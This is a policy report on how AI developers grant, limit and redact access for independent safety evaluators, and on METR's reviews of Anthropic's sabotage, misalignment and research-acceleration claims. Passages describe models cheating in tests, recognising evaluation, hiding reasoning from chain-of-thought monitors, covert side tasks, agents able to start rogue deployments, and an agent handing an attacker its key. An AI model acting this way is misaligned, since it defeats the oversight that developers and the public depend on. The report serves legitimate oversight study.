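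Planted flaws could partly replace back-checks. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an overseer randomly changes what is being monitored and checks whether the monitor reports the change. Auditing games already do something similar with AI models. An overseer could include a model with a known flaw in an evaluator's normal work, but would need the developer's help. An evaluator might miss the flaw through poor skill instead of leniency, so the overseer would have to compare evaluators on the same model.

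How much reform can improve auditing also depends on how much auditors leave out now. Gujarat's auditors reported only about a third of violations, so there was a lot to fix. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI evaluators, because nobody has independently counted the findings they leave out. If they already publish most of what they find, changing who selects and pays them would achieve less.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked in the two regions, and more volunteered for the treatment than were needed. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model well, so random assignment would keep sending a developer the same ones. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor must spend heavily to learn a client's business. That applies strongly to AI, since Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators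 with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests. A 4% loss from familiarity, if it were similar in AI, would be small compared with the benefit of an evaluator that knows where to look.

Central funding alone would probably help less in AI than the Gujarat result suggests. A treated plant could not dismiss its auditor, but an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer to invite it back. If AI evaluation resembles the factory inspections, changing only who pays the evaluator would have an effect closer to 8% than to 80%. Assigning evaluators would address this dependence directly, but developers would have to give up their say over who evaluates them.

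Gujarat's plants and AI developers differ most in the consequences they face after an honest report. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and in the year before the experiment it had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. A developer that receives an accurate but unfavourable report from a voluntary evaluator is more like the plants slightly over the pollution limit, which hardly changed when their auditors became more honest. Independent evaluators are therefore likely to improve outsiders' knowledge more reliably than developers' behaviour.

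Publication could narrow this gap. Gujarat's auditors reported only to the plant and the regulator, while METR publishes its conclusions, so customers, employees and legislators can react. The results from the Indonesian villages suggest that publication matters most when the audience can soon remove the person responsible. A developer's customers and staff can leave at any time, but they may not care enough about an auditor's findings to do so.

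Around 30% of the plants in the Gujarat study filed no audit in a given year, although the law required audits and allowed the regulator to close plants that failed to comply. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file. A frontier developer with something to hide can avoid a voluntary evaluation even more easily, by not arranging one.

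## The terms on which AI developers admit evaluators

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once the plants they audited could neither choose nor pay them. AI developers still choose their evaluators, and the contract between them determines what an evaluator may see, whom it may question and what it may publish. Most of these contracts are private, but since October 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and several evaluators have published summaries of their terms. The summaries establish what a developer is entitled to do, but they are weaker evidence of what it does, because a developer with a broad right to redact may use it sparingly.

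### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to a Reuters report of 15 October that CNA carried. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access and have similar publication rights.

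METR's six-person team is the only one in the third tier. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except on subjects that Anthropic keeps off limits. Anthropic may insist on redactions only in narrow, predefined categories.

Fixing the categories in advance is the most valuable part of this clause, because it stops Anthropic from reading an embarrassing draft and then thinking of a reason to cut it. But if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in activations instead of readable text, the model would be harder to monitor, and because of the ban on sharing model architecture, METR might have to work this out from the model's behaviour.

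SecureBio is in the first tier, so Anthropic can block its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards, so the review will help determine whether SecureBio gets better terms. Developers have the strongest reason to check a text before publication when it covers biology, since a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon. But a right to redact only dangerous details would address that risk, and Anthropic has already accepted narrow redactions with METR.

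Anthropic lists four things an evaluator needs. The first two are expertise and independence, and Infobae reports that the other two are sufficient access and the freedom to publish. Anthropic's first tier therefore leaves out something the company itself considers essential.

Anthropic used a different contract in the spring of 2026, when teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied about 250,000 conversations between users and Claude. Anthropic (2026) explains that it could review their findings on only four grounds: user privacy, the risk of helping people break its usage rules, confidential information, and research accuracy. The contract expressly allowed findings inconvenient to Anthropic. Accuracy is the loosest of the four grounds, because a company can sincerely believe that an unwelcome finding is wrong.

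In practice, Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study. Those categories described how users had got around its safeguards, and Anthropic told the researchers which ones they were and why it had acted. The researchers saw only totals for each category, not the conversations, so they posed less risk to Anthropic than an embedded team would.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report. A review requested by the Trust would at least take the choice of evaluator away from the executives whose work the evaluator was judging.

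### OpenAI's pilots

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI's evaluators would have employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, where it says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

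Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, judging how well the company's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing power and supplies devices and office space. The team will see a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, and a large number of transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

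Transluce controls the text of its report, except that OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase covers far more than Anthropic's predefined categories, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce may tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

It is also not allowed to publish results about any model that OpenAI uses only internally, which is odd because OpenAI says the programme focuses on models during training and internal use. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. Outsiders will therefore struggle to tell whether directors acted on the unpublished findings.

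Apollo Research has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That protects Apollo less than it seems to, because most unfavourable evidence from inside a company will also be confidential. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

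Conversations with staff come with unusually tight conditions. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers will know, as with a flagged redaction, that there is something they cannot see.

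Employees may hesitate to talk even with permission. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers whom it accused of improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. The three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised.

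METR's assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding the results it produces. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR proposed. They have only provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which develops tools for reading models' internals, will help debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi reasonably compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

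Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the radio station that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. thezvi raises the more basic problem that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. By this report's definition, OpenAI has therefore commissioned evaluations and reviews but no audit of its conduct.

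Even so, the terms have improved. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which left the choice to OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, it gave one researcher from METR and one from Redwood three weeks with its monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Apollo and Transluce can now disclose how redactions affect their conclusions, a gain in publication rights within about four months.

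### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a group exercise. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that between March and June all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used the models. METR wrote each company a private report. According to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company then approved the non-public evidence that METR could disclose in its public report, but had no editorial control.

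An approval clause of this kind is stricter than a redaction clause, even if the developer uses it generously. Narrow redaction rights let the developer withhold only evidence it can place in a listed category, whereas an approval clause keeps all evidence secret until the developer agrees to publication. The developer can therefore suppress evidence by not replying.

xAI has signed the White House accord on independent evaluation, as have Google and Meta, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but the accord leaves the conduct of these reviews open. The general support that Microsoft's Satya Nadella has expressed for embedded evaluators likewise settles none of the clauses.

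### Public pledges and private negotiations

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express cited two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators, who said that both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent.

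Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

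Anthropic's reply matches the tiers it published soon afterwards, including the approval clause, but OpenAI's conflicts with its summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not make that disclosure. The anonymous sources may have had an interest in pressuring the companies, but the approval clause and the pilot's terms support the central claim that developers sought control over publication.

Anthropic's change of position also came before the Reuters story, so the story cannot have caused it, though the reporters' questions might have. METR's bargaining power is a plausible explanation, because Anthropic had publicly promised embedded evaluators and few organisations could make that promise credible. A new evaluator has much less bargaining power, which may be why Anthropic offers it worse terms.

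METR published its own proposals on 14 October, calling for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones reports that METR also proposed that month that an evaluator studying unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. In September, evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. These were control over their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. Developers' published terms address protection from retaliation the least. Even if a contract guarantees an evaluator's right to publish this year's report, the developer may still choose not to invite it back.

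Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for privileged access. METR and Redwood provided some direct evidence of this when they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators influenced how they wrote up an incident at OpenAI. Models of repeated access predict this kind of softening, and a right to publish does not prevent it.

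### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to be careful about admitting evaluators. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models and then go to work for a rival. The same information might be useful to criminals or hostile states. Technology companies routinely require the firms they work with to keep information confidential, and Anthropic and OpenAI have more to protect than most, since both are seeking very high stock market valuations.

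METR has had trouble protecting its own systems. METR (2026) discloses that in March 2026 one of its researchers ran a largely AI-written application on a personal server, and a flaw silently disabled the login check. An attacker asked an AI agent on the server for its access key, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits for publicly available models. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems. METR had accidentally exposed a route into a database of unpublished results, and the database mistakenly included some sensitive model output.

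METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, and an independent researcher reported the database flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it. But METR considers both incidents near misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. It also showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publication and changed some minor wording in response.

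These incidents strongly support keeping a developer's secrets on the developer's own machines. Anthropic gives METR's team company hardware, and in the summer pilot OpenAI's devices never left its premises. The incidents do not justify giving the developer control over publication, because deleting a paragraph from a report does not stop a thief from taking the underlying data from a server.

Other precautions can reduce the risk of leaks to rivals. METR (2026) says that it assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, and that only the researchers directly involved know about its work on a non-public model, for which they use codenames. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Reuters reports that developers also discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams, and stopping evaluators from working at two companies at once. Observers could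 do more harm than good, because employees with concerns are unlikely to share them while someone from the company is watching.

The hardest objection to answer is that a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. The amount of computing power behind a model, for example, is commercially valuable and may help an evaluator predict how dangerous the next model will be. Redacting it protects the company but weakens the report. Having a trusted body read the full version can reduce this conflict, as Transluce's arrangement with the Safety and Security Committee does to some extent. But the committee belongs to the foundation behind the company, so its review is less convincing than a regulator's would be.

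The need for secrecy generally justifies secure hardware, checks on evaluators' staff, and narrow redactions that the evaluator can announce, but not a ban on disclosing that redactions exist or a company's right to approve the entire report. A list of permitted interviewees is harder to judge because it protects secrets but also lets the company leave out the employees most critical of it.

### Evaluators' money and staff

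METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It lists foundations, individuals and the UK AISI among its supporters, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models.

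The theft in March gives some idea of what these free tokens are worth. METR overlooked the extra $600,000 partly because it was used to running very large evaluations and partly because it paid no bill that would have revealed the problem. At the thief's rate, a year's credits would cost about $10 million. The free credits are an in-kind subsidy from the companies that METR assesses.

METR could probably pay for much of this itself. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their lowest level would cost up to $600,000, so $71 million would pay for more than 100 of them. Developers therefore have less financial influence over METR than Gujarat's plants had over their auditors, but METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

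It is also short of people. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so a team of six is equivalent to nearly a quarter of them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell is right if an audit means examining the whole company, but six people can still investigate a few questions thoroughly if they choose the questions.

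For-profit evaluators could supply more staff, but they bring closer commercial ties. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it. Accenture may be large enough to meet that standard and still have a lot to lose from a damaging report by Faculty. Goodfire's position is also awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

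### Who can end the arrangement

Developers can also decline to begin or renew an engagement. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic did not let the UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together. Even a government institute therefore had no right to require access to the model.

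Short contracts make it easier for a developer to withdraw access. Journalists would want to know why if OpenAI expelled Transluce in the third week, but few people would notice if it let the six weeks run out and then offered a narrower follow-up. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, and OpenAI may see the first report before they settle them. In the model of repeated access, P, the penalty for withdrawing, falls almost to zero when a contract expires. A longer term, or a duty to explain publicly why an engagement ended, would raise P.

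Evaluators have won most of their concessions on the wording of reports. Developers still control who comes in and whether they return.

| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | Is the developer in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic chooses | OpenAI chooses, and approves Transluce's staff individually | Yes |
| Scope | Covers risks, incidents and practices | Agreed beforehand; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more | Partly at Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI |
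| Material off limits | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, property or technical reasons (Apollo) | Yes, but within narrower limits at Anthropic |
| Conversations with staff | Much as between colleagues | OpenAI approves the interviewees and must confirm what they say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Only at OpenAI |
| Payment | No fee; free tokens | No fee for Transluce; OpenAI pays for computing power | Partly |
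| Redaction | Narrow, predefined categories; METR may object publicly | Confidential or non-public information; evaluators may explain the effect | Yes, but readers can learn of it |
| Approval to publish | Not required (SecureBio, in the first tier, needs it) | Not required, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | Partly |
| Renewal | Anthropic must agree | OpenAI must agree | Yes |

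## METR's reviews of AI developers, 2025 to 2026

METR's published reviews record what developers removed from its reports and, in some cases, what they changed afterwards, whereas a contract establishes only what a developer may remove. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of its models five times, and in May 2026 it published a report covering four companies. Nearly all of this evidence comes from METR and Anthropic, which both benefit if readers think the reviews worked. But METR dated successive versions of some documents and counted the objections in each, so some of the changes are easy to trace.

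### The pilot review, October 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic drafted a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage. It used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument relied on claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

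METR saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by a team inside Anthropic, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, such as that nobody had secretly trained the model to perform worse at something Anthropic's safety policy covers. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched Anthropic's. A single interview might expose a careless answer, but it offers little protection against deliberate deception by the company.

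The checklist's most useful result concerned the chain of thought. If a developer rewards or penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it is doing, which would mislead anyone monitoring it. Anthropic first told METR that it had done a negligible amount of this kind of training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

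METR's main remaining disagreement was that it thought Opus 4 might have bad habits simple enough to follow without reasoning about them in words, which a monitor reading the chain of thought would miss. METR considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

Anthropic withheld little. It redacted details of how it filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ, and how its internal research was going, and METR judged these redactions reasonable. At METR's suggestion, the final report stated that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing power behind Opus 4, although METR could not directly verify the estimate. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes.

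An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. This improved the report, but the public sees only the corrected report and a milder review, and could easily conclude that Anthropic's first attempt was better than it was.

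### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March 2026

METR avoided this problem in its next review by publishing two versions. One covers Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 as it stood on 11 February 2026, and the other covers a revision from 3 March. METR advised readers to use the first.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared answers to more than two dozen questions, another internal critique, and five passages that it had redacted from the public report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

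One of METR's two main objections was that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised that it was being tested. METR had seen worse behaviour in its own tests, where it caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor in 5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to the system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, three of the 16 had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have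 pressured them.

METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February and received the revised report six days later. The revision resolved two significant objections and six minor ones. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic traced misalignment mainly to one stage of training when other stages could also cause it, and that Anthropic had not specified which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Anthropic could fix problems like these by rewriting its argument. METR's list of resolved objections does not include its doubts about models recognising tests, or its complaint that Anthropic had not directly measured how well the model could reason covertly. Resolving those would have required new experiments, which Anthropic could hardly have designed and run in six days.

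In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one experiment, on how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

METR thought that publishing the five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. METR made one change to its own text in response to Anthropic's review, rewording a minor point to reveal less about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor. METR also wrote its review knowing that Anthropic had the right to veto all of it, though Anthropic did not do so.

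### Automated research, May 2026

METR's May review was its harshest up to then. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that the argument considered only full automation, when AI might speed up research dangerously before it could do the whole job.

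METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. On the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Adding this evidence made the review more informative but also easier to misuse, because a company can quote the agreement and leave out the reason for it. METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five reviews, but a reader who knew only that would miss most of what METR found.

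The revision that followed is harder to assess than the one in March. METR again told readers to prefer its original review to the updated one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

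By August, Anthropic had gone further. Its *Risk Report* (2026) records that it had updated its threshold for the automation of AI research, and discloses roughly how much AI was speeding that research up. METR had criticised the lack of attention to this subject three months earlier. Still, Anthropic's models were doing more of its research every month, so it would have had to address acceleration soon even without METR's criticism.

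### The Frontier Risk Report, May 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents the results of the group exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the companies' internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought.

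METR concluded that between mid-February and mid-March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

The companies could decide whether METR published their non-public information, but they did not control the rest of the public text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more independence than earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval.

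METR openly acknowledges that it made concessions in return. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information, so it could read its private report first. As in Dye's model, readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked its report. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR pointed this out only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

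METR also acknowledges that smaller decisions were affected by its need for good relations with the companies. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but these choices are further evidence that evaluators soften reports to keep their access.

The most damaging of these concessions may be that METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Comparisons between plants gave the nuclear industry's inspectors much of their influence. A report that describes four AI developers without indicating which is worst gives none of them much reason to catch up. The private reports may have had more effect, but the public cannot see them.

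### Misalignment risk, October 2026

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part of the August report that deals with models acting against their developers' intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report, because Anthropic engaged them before it announced employee-level access. They describe the review as relatively lightweight.

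METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. This reassurance weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

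Anthropic's contract allowed it to veto this review or redact any part of it, but it did neither, even though the review judged its work severely. After hearing from the company, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method but did not change any conclusions. The review is the best evidence in this series that broad contractual powers do not always lead to censorship.

### The assessment of acceleration, November 2026

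Even after the critical review in May, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access than before, from 12 August to 29 October, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Such a speed-up matters for safety because dangerous abilities could appear before anyone had prepared for them.

METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time employees over those 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and forecasts, and they interviewed about 15 people. According to the assessment, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interviews could not cover particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive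 to share.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate depends a good deal on the method of calculation.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
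|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku system card because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. Access to these models helped because they make it hard to believe that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that it did.

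METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. If progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate and the causes simply add up, AI contributed about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. Staff using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

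METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR published a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But it accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. METR's own staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, so an outsider who saw it all might have reached a different estimate.

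Anthropic had redacted very little from METR's earlier reviews, even when it had the power to veto them. The difference is probably due to what METR had seen, since a reviewer who has spent 11 weeks with a company's training data knows far more trade secrets than one who has read only its risk report. Deeper access may therefore make an evaluator's conclusion more reliable but reduce the evidence it can publish.

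METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" how much research was accelerating (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

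The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would have assumed a wider margin than Anthropic's own figures supported. Only someone with both versions could have noticed this, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it.

It is unclear how much the assessment as a whole harmed Anthropic. The company was about to go public, and investors may see rapid progress as good news. Anthropic's tolerance of this report is therefore weaker evidence that partial openness is stable than its tolerance of the October review, which directly criticised its safety work.

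### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, is its responsible scaling officer, the executive responsible for its safety policy. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He adds that METR was free to reach its own conclusions, and that many of them match his.

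The argument is reasonable for a training technique that a rival could copy, but almost any good evidence about why research is accelerating would also help others accelerate. Under this argument, the public will get the least evidence about the subject where it needs evidence most. thezvi suggests Congress subpoena the full version. McCandlish does not address private disclosure of that kind in his statement, though he says Anthropic is still weighing the pros and cons of the redactions.

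### The safety-policy threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating the company's research. METR had called it only plausible that the July models crossed an early warning threshold. After reading the acceleration assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Anthropic gave two answers within days of each other. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2, it decided that the model did not trigger the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi considers that decision impossible to justify with confidence after METR's report. But in its amended S-1 of 10 November, the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations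 of current models.

The two answers are compatible, because the policy applies to acceleration that Anthropic observes or expects. The second answer is the more important concession, and it came five days after METR published. METR probably made it harder for Anthropic to say anything else, since investors could read the estimate of 1.9. But McCandlish had announced on the day of METR's report that Anthropic would soon explain where it stood relative to its policy. The company might have reached the same conclusion from its own data, which METR also used.

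### Changes to documents, safeguards and decisions

Changes to documents are the easiest to credit to METR. In the first two reviews, METR dropped specific objections after Anthropic revised its report, and recorded which ones or how many. Improving a report's argument does not by itself make a model safer, but it can reveal a mistake about the model, as it did when Anthropic re-examined the pressure on its models' reasoning.

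The evidence on safeguards is more mixed. In March, METR advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming agent, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. By August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, every action the agents took passed through a monitor that could block it, and a second system reviewed their activity afterwards. The first monitor blocked roughly one decision in 47,000.

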